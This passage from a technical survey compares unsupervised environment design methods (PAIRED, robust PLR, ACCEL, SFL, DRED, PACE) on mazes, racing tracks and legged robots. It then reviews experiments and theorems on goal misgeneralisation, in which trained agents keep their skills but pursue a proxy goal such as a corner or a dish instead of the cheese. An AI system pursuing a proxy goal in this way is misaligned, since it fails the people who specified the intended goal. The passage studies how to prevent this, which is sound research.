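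### PAIRED and domain randomisation in mazes

Dennis and colleagues trained five students with each method and gave every student ten attempts at each of six kinds of test maze. Two kinds differed from the training mazes only in their number of wall blocks, and one had four simple rooms. The other three were much harder: a grid of sixteen rooms, a spiral called Labyrinth, and Maze, whose dead ends force the student to turn back. The table shows success rates on Labyrinth and Maze.

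| Method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimising adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

The researchers' explanation is that PAIRED's training levels, seen through the student's small field of view, look much like parts of a real maze. Random placement rarely produces such views. However, each percentage comes from only 50 attempts, so 18% means nine successes, and one good student could have produced them all.

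Another experiment tested the hopping robot with new values for its mass and friction. The PAIRED students performed better than those trained against a return-minimising adversary, but this experiment had no domain randomisation baseline.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods again in 2021, with ten training runs per method and 250 million steps per run. Every method, including domain randomisation, trained on mazes with 25 wall placements. The table shows average returns on eight test mazes. A success earns 1 minus the fraction of the time limit used, and a failure earns 0.

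| Test maze | Domain randomisation | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
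| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Robust PLR's average rose to 0.7 after 500 million steps, when it had made as many learning updates as plain PLR. Its students had learned something close to the right-hand rule, always following the wall on one's right.

### Why the result reversed

The number of wall blocks probably explains much of the reversal. In 2020, PAIRED's adversary could place up to 50 blocks, but the domain randomisation baseline placed only 25. Placing 25 blocks at random turns about 23 of the 169 tiles into walls, compared with about 43 for 50 blocks, so domain randomisation trained on much emptier mazes.

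Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED also does worse than domain randomisation when both get 50 blocks. It did better only when it had twice as many blocks. At 50 blocks, random mazes are often complex enough to teach good navigation. After 500 million steps, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze except Maze and PerfectMaze. The researchers chose 25 blocks for their main comparison because the 50-block mazes were too easy to show differences between the methods.

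Other changes may have contributed. The PAIRED students of 2020 trained for 3 billion steps, 12 times as many as in the 2021 comparison. The 2021 version also made fewer passes over each batch of episodes, and its adversary placed the start and goal after the walls instead of before them. PAIRED still used more computing time than the other methods, as a run of 250 million steps took about 160 hours with PAIRED, 100 with PLR and 40 with domain randomisation.

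The comparison also depended on the choice of test mazes. PAIRED did at least as well as domain randomisation on the two labyrinths and on Maze and Maze2, and it would have come out slightly ahead if the test set had contained only labyrinths and branching mazes. Half of its total deficit came from SixteenRooms2.

### Driving on Formula One tracks

Jiang and colleagues also tested their car-racing students on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. These tracks are too intricate to draw with the 12 control points that define a training track, so they lie outside the set of levels Θ. The table shows each method's average return over all the tracks and on its worst track. PAIRED's overall average is again computed from its results on the individual tracks.

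| Method | Average over 20 tracks | Average on its worst track |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 341 | 115 |
| PAIRED | 26 | −119 |
| REPAIRED | 293 | 7 |
| PLR | 408 | 84 |
| Robust PLR | 534 | 228 |
| AttentionAgent | 477 | −192 |

Robust PLR beat plain PLR by a wide margin although it made half as many gradient updates. This is the best early evidence for the advice from equilibrium theory to stop learning from random levels. It doesn't confirm the theory's explanation, because nobody measured regret on the tracks.

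AttentionAgent is an earlier driving system that trained a population of 256 agents for 8.2 billion steps. The researchers had only one trained copy, so its results may be partly due to luck. Robust PLR did better on average with a simpler network and a tiny fraction of the training.

Domain randomisation was much more competitive in car racing than in the mazes. The agent earns reward for each new piece of track it covers, so it gets useful feedback even early in training, and random tracks sometimes include hairpin bends like those on real circuits.

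### ACCEL and the faster reimplementations

Parker-Holder and colleagues followed robust PLR with ACCEL and reported better transfer in mazes and on BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task. Mead and colleagues later compared scores in the standard mazes, and their own, MNA, did better than positive value loss (PVL) and MaxMC both in ACCEL, which edits levels, and in PLR, which doesn't.

Research sped up when programmers rewrote the test domains in JAX, a Python library that runs whole simulations on graphics processors. According to Rutherford and colleagues, JAX cut training times by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Two libraries, *minimax* (2023) and *JaxUED* (2024), implement UED algorithms in JAX, which makes it much easier to run several methods with the same student and number of seeds.

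The differences between methods often shrank in the new implementations. Rutherford and colleagues used JaxUED's versions of PLR and ACCEL as baselines for their learnability method, SFL. With ten training runs in the standard mazes, most methods performed about equally well on the hand-designed test levels. In single-agent JaxNav, the robot navigation domain, all of them had similar average success rates on random solvable maps.

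In the four-robot version of JaxNav, PLR and ACCEL did not beat domain randomisation, while SFL beat all three. Some test maps had as many as ten robots, although every training map had four. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-Minigrid, even when given no more computing time than PLR.

SFL doesn't lead in every domain. Mead and colleagues found that it did poorly in mazes with a key and a locked door. They suggest that learnability leaves out useful information because it depends only on whether an attempt succeeds, not on what happens along the way.

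### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The leading method in this period also depended on the domain. Of the methods described earlier, DEGen led in the key mazes, NCC with learnability in XLand-Minigrid, and FGE in the avoidance tasks. These studies used different training budgets and baselines, so their results don't combine into one ranking.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, stopped estimating regret and scored a level by how much it changes the student's policy. The student plays a new level, and the program makes a trial update to the policy's weights without keeping it. The score is

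(1/α) × (length of the weight change)²

where α is the step size. For a small step along the gradient, this is approximately how much the step improves the student's objective on that level. The researchers offer the derivation as motivation, since real training updates are more complicated.

In the standard mazes, PACE's interquartile mean was 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the strongest baseline. In Craftax it was 0.694, also the highest. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, so it is less sensitive to outliers than an ordinary mean, but it excludes the worst quarter of the scores, which matters most to a minimax method.

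PACE's average in that quarter can be roughly estimated from its optimality gap in the mazes, which the same paper gives as 0.172. The optimality gap is normally the average shortfall from a perfect score. If no score exceeds 1, the middle half, which averaged 0.964, contributes only 0.018 to this gap. Nearly all the rest must come from the worst quarter, which would then average only about 0.4. By the same calculation, the strongest baseline's worst quarter would average between 0.19 and 0.38, so PACE probably still did better there.

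### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

The broadest of the recent comparisons uses simulated four-legged robots instead of mazes. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five robots with 14 curricula, running each combination five times for a total of 350 runs. Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, step height and gap width. The policy can't see the terrain, so the robot has to react to what it feels. An attempt succeeds if the robot doesn't fall and ends far enough from where it started.

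The benchmark includes two kinds of domain randomisation that most earlier papers left out. One trains only on terrain at a tenth of full difficulty, and the other draws a random difficulty for each terrain. The benchmark also includes Terrain-CL, an adaptation of a standard robotics curriculum that makes the terrain harder when at least half the attempts succeed, and easier when the robots cover less than half the distance they should.

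The table shows success rates, in percent, on kinds of terrain that no method trained on, such as regular stairs, trenches and waves.

| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full range | 52.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 9.9 |
| Domain randomisation, easy levels | 55.4 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 8.0 |
| Domain randomisation, mixed difficulty | 58.5 | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 11.8 |
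| Terrain-CL | 58.9 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 42.8 | 11.9 |
| Robust PLR with PVL | 55.1 | 38.3 | 24.1 | 37.0 | 10.2 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 55.9 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 45.2 | 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 57.5 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 17.1 |
| ACCEL with larger edits | 59.0 | 42.2 | 25.8 | 41.6 | 13.8 |
| PAIRED | 50.4 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 14.9 |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 39.9 | 21.1 | 0.1 | 35.2 | 23.2 |

A different method performed best on each robot. PAIRED with two-way cloning did best on Spot, but its students almost never succeeded on Go2.

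The researchers also counted how often each method was the best or not significantly worse than the best, using four sets of test levels per robot. Terrain-CL met this standard in 13 of the 20 cases, ACCEL in 11, and full-range domain randomisation in none. These counts need some caution, because a method whose runs vary widely is harder to distinguish from the best. On W01-TEK's random terrain, PAIRED with two-way cloning counted as one of the top methods with an average of 70%, while easy-level domain randomisation, at 90% with very little variation, did not.

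Full-range domain randomisation was at a particular disadvantage because Gilewicz and colleagues set the terrain ranges to suit W01-TEK, and the same terrain was much harder for the other robots. At full difficulty, no method exceeded 5% on Go2, Barkour or Spot, so a student that trains on the full range with one of these robots spends much of its training on terrain it can't cross.

Choosing a better range helped at least as much as selecting levels by estimated regret. Robust PLR with PVL beat full-range domain randomisation on all five robots, but mixed-difficulty domain randomisation beat robust PLR on four of them. A reader who saw only the comparison with the full-range version would credit the regret score with an improvement that a simple change to the random distribution can also provide.

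The easy start in the paper's title matters most on familiar terrain. On random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, Go1 students trained only on easy levels succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 46% for robust PLR with PVL. But on the new kinds of terrain, ACCEL beat easy-level training on every robot, by 2 to 10 percentage points. Selecting and editing levels therefore seems to improve transfer beyond what an easy start can provide. It is less clear whether ACCEL needs a regret score for this, since Terrain-CL uses only success and distance and beat ACCEL on three of the five robots.

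In the same benchmark, learnability gave better average transfer than PVL on all five robots when used in robust PLR, although the difference was under one point on two of them. In ACCEL with larger edits, PVL did better on four of the five. PVL does better here than in JaxNav, possibly because the value function receives a terrain scan that the policy doesn't, so it can distinguish between levels when it predicts returns.

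### Average return and worst-case regret

Even a large and consistent lead in these tests wouldn't prove that a method had found a better minimax regret policy. A student's average score depends on which levels the testers chose, while its worst-case regret depends on the level where it falls furthest short of optimal performance. In the Formula One tests, for example, AttentionAgent's average was 69 points higher than plain PLR's, but it earned −192 on its worst track, while PLR's lowest track average was 84. PLR beat domain randomisation on average, but its result on its worst track was slightly lower.

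Jiang and colleagues also compared each method's lowest return in ten attempts at each track, and robust PLR's was often the highest. They take this as evidence that robust PLR comes closer to a minimax regret policy than PAIRED does. But these returns don't measure regret without the best achievable return for each track. That return may be low on a difficult track, so a student can score badly there with little regret. A low return on one attempt may also reflect an unlucky start or an unsteady driver.

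Many test levels, such as the Formula One tracks, lie outside Θ, so the equilibrium theorems don't apply to them. A perfect minimax regret policy over the training levels could fail on these test levels. Good transfer requires some similarity between the two sets that the theory doesn't describe.

An average score can also hide an even split between two methods. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) compares ACCEL with another method, SHED, on landing a simulated spacecraft. ACCEL did better in some test environments and SHED in others.

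### Testing on the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues proposed an evaluation closer to what minimax training promises. It measures the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success, which is the average success rate on the worst α% of levels:

1. The program samples 10,000 random levels and keeps only solvable ones in the set.
2. The trained student plays each level ten times.
3. The program picks the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
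4. The student plays those levels again, and its average success rate on the new attempts is the result.

Each student has its own set of worst levels, so a method can't do well merely because a hand-designed test misses its weaknesses. If only success matters and every level is solvable, regret equals the failure rate, so one minus the CVaR is the student's average regret on the selected levels.

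The second round of attempts in step 4 is important because it keeps chance failures in the first round from lowering the score. Gilewicz and colleagues give an example with 2,000 levels on which the student's true success rate is always 50%. After four attempts per level, the student will have no successes on about 6% of the levels and one success on another 25%, purely by chance. Selecting the worst quarter and scoring it on the same attempts gives a success rate of 19% instead of 50%. For their benchmark, they have the student play every level in two separate rounds, use each round to select levels for scoring on the other, and average the results.

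Fresh attempts remove this bias but leave a smaller one in the other direction. Some levels enter the worst group through bad luck and displace harder levels, so the student looks somewhat more robust than it is. More attempts per level reduce the problem.

This evaluation showed differences that the averages did not. In single-agent JaxNav, where all the methods had similar averages, SFL did better over a wide range of small values of α. In the standard mazes, most methods were also close on the hand-designed levels, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst levels. These results are stronger evidence against the usual regret scores than any difference in average return, because they measure the robustness that regret training is meant to provide.

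Rutherford and colleagues also compared methods one level at a time by counting how many levels one method solved more often than another. In JaxNav, every method solved a large share of the maps reliably, and SFL did better than the other methods on most of the rest. Some differences will appear by chance even between two identical students. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore calculate the average difference that chance alone would produce and use it as a reference.

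CVaR doesn't measure worst-case regret, because it depends on random sampling. If a student always fails one kind of solvable level that makes up one in 100,000 random levels, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. If that kind makes up one in 10,000, the sample will contain one on average. It would be one of the 100 levels in the worst 1%, so it could change the result by at most one percentage point. An adversary that searched for the finished student's failures could find such levels, but only if it avoided the estimation errors made by the adversaries used in training.

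CVaR also requires excluding impossible levels. This is fairly easy in JaxNav, since a program can check for a path to the goal. For a walking robot, it is hard to tell which terrain is passable, so the worst quarter of levels may include terrain that no policy could cross.

### When the designer knows something about deployment

All these measurements rest on the assumption that minimax regret is the right target. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from the group that developed a method called DRED, argues that minimax regret is often not the right target because designers usually know something about the levels an agent will face.

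Its example is a robot looking for the exit of a cave. In real caves, plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside, so the robot should head for plants. But Θ contains every arrangement of tiles, including caves with lava next to the exit. A regret-maximising adversary may choose many of these because the student finds them hard, and the student may then learn to ignore plants or even avoid them.

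Invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose the best achievable return is 0.9 in every cave, and the designer can choose between two policies.

| Policy | Return with plants near the exit | Return with lava near the exit | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the plants | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Search everywhere | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The minimax regret policy is the exhaustive search. If a share q of real caves have lava near the exit, following the plants earns 0.9 − 0.8q on average, which is more than the exhaustive search's 0.6 whenever q is below 37.5%. A designer confident that such caves are rare has good reason to reject the minimax regret policy.

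DRED (Data-Regularised Environment Design) addresses this by starting with a limited set of realistic levels. It trains a generative model on them and makes new levels by blending pairs of existing ones, which tends to preserve patterns such as plants near the exit. The post reports that DRED did better on held-out levels than students trained only on the starting set. Robust PLR and ACCEL drifted from the realistic levels early in training and did poorly even on the starting set, including when their buffers initially contained those levels. On unusual levels that kept the same patterns, DRED did two to three times as well as the next best method.

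Proponents of minimax regret can reply that they never meant it for situations like this. Dennis and colleagues write that UED may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the test environment or can easily list the important cases. They recommend it for ambitious real-world uses that are hard to model. A designer who knows that some levels never occur can also remove them from Θ. If the caves with lava near the exit are removed, following the plants has zero regret and is therefore the minimax regret policy. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods can't be expected to transfer well if Θ poorly matches the target domain.

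This reply works when the designer knows either almost nothing or exactly which levels are impossible, but it is weaker when the designer's knowledge is between these extremes. If the misleading caves exist but make up at most 10% of the total, removing them leaves the robot unprepared, while keeping them lets the adversary use them at any frequency. At 10%, the exhaustive search loses 0.22 points of average return. SAMPLR can correct for this only if the designer knows the real frequencies and can separate the relevant facts from the rest of the level. Limiting the adversary to plausible frequencies would be a natural compromise, but PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL do not do this.

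DRED relies on an assumption too, namely that its starting levels represent the conditions the agent will face. If the designer's sample contains no caves with lava near the exit but half of the real caves have it, following the plants earns 0.5 on average, while searching everywhere earns 0.6.

The post also argues more generally against explaining good transfer by minimax regret. Training uses a finite number of levels, and a student that recognises each one and has memorised its best route has zero regret on all of them. In one example, a student could reach the goal in any level by following blue tiles, but one training level has a shorter path of black tiles. The memorising student therefore has lower worst-case regret over the training levels than a student that follows blue tiles, but only the one following blue tiles succeeds on a new level that looks the same at the start.

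This doesn't contradict the equilibrium theorems, which concern regret over all of Θ, but it does mean that low regret on the stored levels is poor evidence of low regret elsewhere. Memorised routes would have high regret on levels outside the buffer, and robust PLR and ACCEL keep adding new levels, which makes memorising harder. The DRED paper proposes another reason why replay by value loss helps transfer, which is that it limits how much the student's internal representation reveals about which training level it is in.

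## Experiments on goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Its experiments mostly used training levels on which the intended goal and a proxy goal required the same behaviour, so training could not correct a student that had learned the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour in only a small share of levels. They controlled how rare these levels were and had an oracle for true regret, so failures to find high-regret levels can be distinguished from failures to score levels accurately.

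### Distinguishing levels

Formally, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, if the cheese is in the top-left corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A maze with unreachable cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy does equally badly there.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best achievable return on the intended goal. One such policy is enough because a proxy goal may not determine all of the student's behaviour. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and not in the corner, and reaching it earns 1, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. The best return is about 0.98. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there earns 0, while one that visits the corner first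 and reaches the cheese after 60 steps in total earns about 0.94. Both are optimal for the proxy goal if they take a shortest route to the corner, but only the first does badly on the intended goal.

Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β after deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the student then almost never meets a conflict between the goals in training but meets one almost every time it is used.

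### What high average return permits

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed distribution. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may wholly pursue the proxy goal and fall more than βC short of the best average return at deployment.

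For example, if α = 0.01, the proxy-following mouse loses nothing on 99% of training levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. Training that is accurate only to within ε = 0.02 can therefore produce this near-optimal policy. If β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the same mouse can lose more than 0.72 on average at deployment.

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. A mouse that follows the cheese also meets the standard, and which behaviour training produces depends on which one the network learns more easily.

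More accurate training would rule out the bad policy. If the student can see the whole level, its average regret on the distinguishing training levels is at most ε/α, as in the earlier bound for imperfect players. Keeping this bound at 0.1 requires ε = 0.001 when α = 0.01, but ε = 0.000001 when α = 0.00001.

### What low worst-case regret rules out

According to the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average return at deployment. This holds for any deployment distribution over the levels in Θ. The argument has three steps:

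1. Because the student sees the level, the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.
3. Its average regret is then at most ε under any distribution of levels. Average regret is the same as the shortfall in average return, because one policy can be optimal everywhere.

The argument does not depend on α or the proxy goal. With ε = 0.02, the mouse loses at most 0.02 on average at deployment, however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal under every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. Only a policy that meets the minimax regret standard can therefore give this full protection.

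However, ε measures different things in the two theorems. A policy within 0.02 of the best average can fail completely on 2% of levels, whereas one within 0.02 of minimax regret can't lose more than 0.02 on any level. The second theorem therefore assumes a much stronger training result and doesn't show how to obtain it.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the adversary gets worse. Suppose that, for every student policy, the adversary finds levels where its regret is within η of the maximum, and that the student's regret is within ε of the lowest possible against this adversary. The shortfall at deployment is then at most ε + η, or 0.12 if ε = 0.02 and η = 0.1. As before, η can be close to 1 if the adversary never finds the distinguishing levels.

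Partial observability adds a different term. Let g be the smallest possible worst-case regret over all levels minus the smallest possible average regret on the deployment levels. The limit on average regret at deployment becomes ε + g. For example, some levels in Θ may depend on a fact hidden from the student, so that no student can get its worst-case regret below 0.5, while the deployment levels are all ordinary mazes where zero regret is possible. Then g = 0.5, and if ε = 0.02, the student's average regret at deployment may be as high as 0.52. A student could pursue a proxy goal about half the time in these mazes without violating the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective as Beukman and colleagues do, so that training continues to reduce regret where it can.

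### Three grid worlds

The experiments use three small worlds, each adapted from an earlier test of goal misgeneralisation.

| World | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
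| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce on ordinary levels, so collecting all of them is sensible. On distinguishing levels, the mouse can use only three of the ten keys, and a detour to collect the other seven delays the reward. The distinction between ordinary and distinguishing levels is approximate, because an unusual layout can put all the keys on the way to the chests.

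Every maze has 13 × 13 tiles, each a wall with probability 25%, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The student sees the whole maze, as the theorems assume. The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 in factors of ten and added 0 and 1 for comparison. For each setting, they trained eight students in Cheese in the Corner, three in Cheese on a Dish and five in Keys and Chests, then tested each student on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

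The study compares domain randomisation with robust PLR and ACCEL. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change walls or the mouse's starting tile but couldn't move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make variants of distinguishing levels it had already found, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Each regret method ran with two scores:

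- **Sampled score:** the highest return the student has ever achieved on the level, minus its latest average return there. This resembles MaxMC but uses actual returns instead of value predictions.
- **Oracle score:** the level's true best return, minus the student's latest average return.

In the cheese worlds, a shortest-path search finds the best return. In Keys and Chests, the solver checks 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and three chests. This is practical only because the levels are small.

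### How rare the levels could be

Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralisation in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. These thresholds are rough because the experiments varied α in factors of ten. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in a modified version of CoinRun, a platform game.

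Below the thresholds, the students still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they earned little real reward but often reached the corner or the dish, or carried many keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this by scoring the trained students on the proxy goal, which was never a training reward. The results are good evidence that the students had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

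The regret methods generally tolerated rarer distinguishing levels:

| World | Domain randomisation | Regret methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Needs about 10% | All hold at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Needs about 1% | Generally hold at shares where domain randomisation fails |
| Keys and Chests | Needs about 10% | ACCEL with the oracle holds at every positive share tested; ACCEL with the sampled score does worse than domain randomisation |

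ACCEL with the oracle score was robust in all three worlds, even at α = 0.00001. Robust PLR with the sampled score was the least robust regret method overall. Except with the sampled score in Keys and Chests, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels much more often than the random generator produced them. The second theorem relies on this mechanism.

Every method gets the same number of learning steps, 200 million in the cheese worlds and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The regret methods also play levels purely to score them, so they use about three times as many environment steps in total. To check whether extra experience alone would help, the researchers trained domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish. At α = 0.001, it gradually stopped misgeneralising. At lower values of α, it still did worse than most of the regret methods did with 200 million learning steps.

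In Cheese on a Dish, the thresholds also depend on the student's input. The student observes the maze as several grids of zeros and ones, each marking one kind of object. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn. When only one grid marked the dish, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even at small α. Extra copies made domain randomisation much more vulnerable but had little effect on the regret methods. The 1% threshold therefore depends partly on this design choice, and another network or way of presenting the maze could change it.

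Return-minimising adversaries did not prevent goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the regret score in robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL with the negative of the student's return. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffers were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The students did badly even on ordinary levels. These results match the early objection to maximin training.

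### Finding a level and multiplying it

Robust PLR can replay a level only after the random generator has produced it. If distinguishing levels have a frequency of 0.00001, the chance that 100,000 independent draws include none is

(1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

In a slow simulator with a budget of 100,000 levels, more than a third of training runs would never include a distinguishing level, so even a perfect regret score couldn't help them.

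The grid worlds run fast enough to avoid this problem. Under the published settings, robust PLR would sample about 3.1 million random levels during 200 million learning steps, if each of its 256 parallel environments gets a new level in every scoring round. About 31 of those levels would be distinguishing at α = 0.00001. ACCEL would sample half as many random levels, of which about 16 would be distinguishing. For either method, the chance of sampling no distinguishing levels is below one in a million.

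If robust PLR misgeneralises at this frequency, the reason is therefore unlikely to be that it finds no distinguishing levels at all. However, robust PLR finds one only about every 200 learning updates, and the student may learn the route through that maze without learning to follow the cheese in general. ACCEL can make many variants of each distinguishing level it finds, with different walls and starting tiles. Its edits don't move the cheese, so by this count the student sees only about 16 cheese positions away from the corner. With the oracle score, this was apparently enough variety.

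A student that succeeds on average can still fail in particular levels. The researchers tested one trained student per setting in Cheese in the Corner, placing the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. More advanced methods and larger values of α usually produced students that reliably reached the cheese in more positions, but some students still did not reach it reliably in others. A minimax regret policy would reach the cheese reliably in every solvable maze.

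### Why the sampled score failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, domain randomisation did better than ACCEL with the sampled score. The oracle version of ACCEL used the same edits and did well, so the sampled score was the main problem.

Like MaxMC, the sampled score can register only returns that the student has already achieved. On ordinary levels, ten chests make it fairly easy to open one by chance after finding a key. On distinguishing levels, chests are much rarer. The highest return so far can then be far below the best achievable return, which makes a serious failure look like a minor one. Invented numbers illustrate the effect:

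| Level | Best achievable return | Highest return so far | Latest average return | Sampled score | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The sampled score ranks the ordinary level above the distinguishing one, although the student's regret is more than three times as large on the latter. Replay then gives the student less practice on distinguishing levels when it should give more, whereas domain randomisation keeps them at their original frequency.

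A level's first score is also based on very little play. Each environment runs for 128 steps per round, the same as the time limit for an episode. If each environment has its own level, a student that runs out of time completes only one episode on that level. On a new level, the student's highest and average returns are then identical, so the sampled score is 0 whatever the true regret.

The biased score reduced ACCEL's performance more than robust PLR's. Editing high-scoring levels produces more levels of the same kind, so a mistake in the ranking can spread through the buffer. The same ability makes ACCEL so effective with the oracle. In a related failure, PLR with PVL performed poorly in the key mazes of Mead and colleagues.

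Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation. They suggest improving the regret score by estimating the best return with a separate policy, as PAIRED does, or with a value network. However, a second policy trained on the same levels could learn the same proxy goal.

### Letting edits change the goal's position

In another set of experiments, ACCEL's edits could create distinguishing levels. ACCEL made 12 small edits to each copied level, and the four versions differed in whether any of these edits could move the cheese or, in Keys and Chests, swap the numbers of keys and chests. The percentages below are for Cheese in the Corner at α = 0.01 and count any level with the cheese outside the corner as distinguishing.

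| Version | How edits treat the cheese | Copy of a distinguishing level is also distinguishing | Copy of an ordinary level becomes distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Never move it | 100% | 0% |
| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of redrawing its position at the training frequencies | 36% | 0.6% |
| Constant | The last edit always redraws its position at the training frequencies | 1% | 1% |
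| Unrestricted | The last edit moves it to a random free tile | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The main experiments used the identity version, which did best, followed by the binomial version and then the constant version. In these worlds, keeping and multiplying rare levels that had already been found was more useful than a small chance of creating new ones. But in Keys and Chests with the sampled score, the binomial version did as badly as the identity version, so changing the editing method didn't fix the bad ranking.

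The unrestricted version of ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either score. ACCEL can therefore prevent goal misgeneralisation even when the original training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, provided that its edits can create them.

For this to work, the designer must allow edits to move the cheese. Listing the movable objects in a grid maze is much easier than listing all the ways a real environment could separate an intended goal from its proxies.

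### If training never separates the goals

The second theorem covers only the levels in Θ. If all of these are non-distinguishing, a proxy-following student can have zero regret on every level, so the adversary cannot find one with positive regret.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related lemma about two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training environment but differ greatly in some other environment. If training may produce any capable agent that is optimal for the intended goal in the training environments, it may produce one that pursues the other goal outside them. Changing how often each training environment appears can't remove this possibility.

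Training levels don't necessarily have to cover every deployment situation. In one experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese on distinguishing training levels to a square region around the top-left corner, then tested the students with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The regret methods still increased the share of distinguishing levels and in some cases prevented goal misgeneralisation, while students trained with domain randomisation earned low returns whatever the region's size. Training with the cheese slightly away from the corner can evidently teach a student to seek it farther away, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

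For more realistic tasks, the researchers propose getting a wide range of levels from simulators or from learned models that generate environments. If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, they suggest other approaches, such as an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

### If the reward is wrong on rare levels

The theorem also assumes that the reward function correctly specifies the intended goal. The adversary maximises regret according to that function, so an error in it that affects very few levels can still change what the student learns.

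Suppose that, in Cheese on a Dish, a programming mistake gives the reward for the dish instead of the cheese on one level in 10,000. An episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. Without discounting, a student that always goes to the cheese loses only 0.0001 in average return, so the mistake would barely affect ordinary training. But the student's regret on the faulty level is 1, which makes that level ideal for the adversary.

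If the student can recognise the faulty level, minimax regret training teaches it to choose the dish there. The result is worse if the faulty level looks exactly like a correct one. A student that chooses the cheese with probability c has a regret of c on the faulty level and 1 − c on the correct one. The minimax regret choice is c = 0.5 however often the faulty level occurs, so the student goes to the wrong object half the time even when the reward is correct.

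Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain on rare distinguishing levels. Their experiments don't test this, since every level uses the correct reward.

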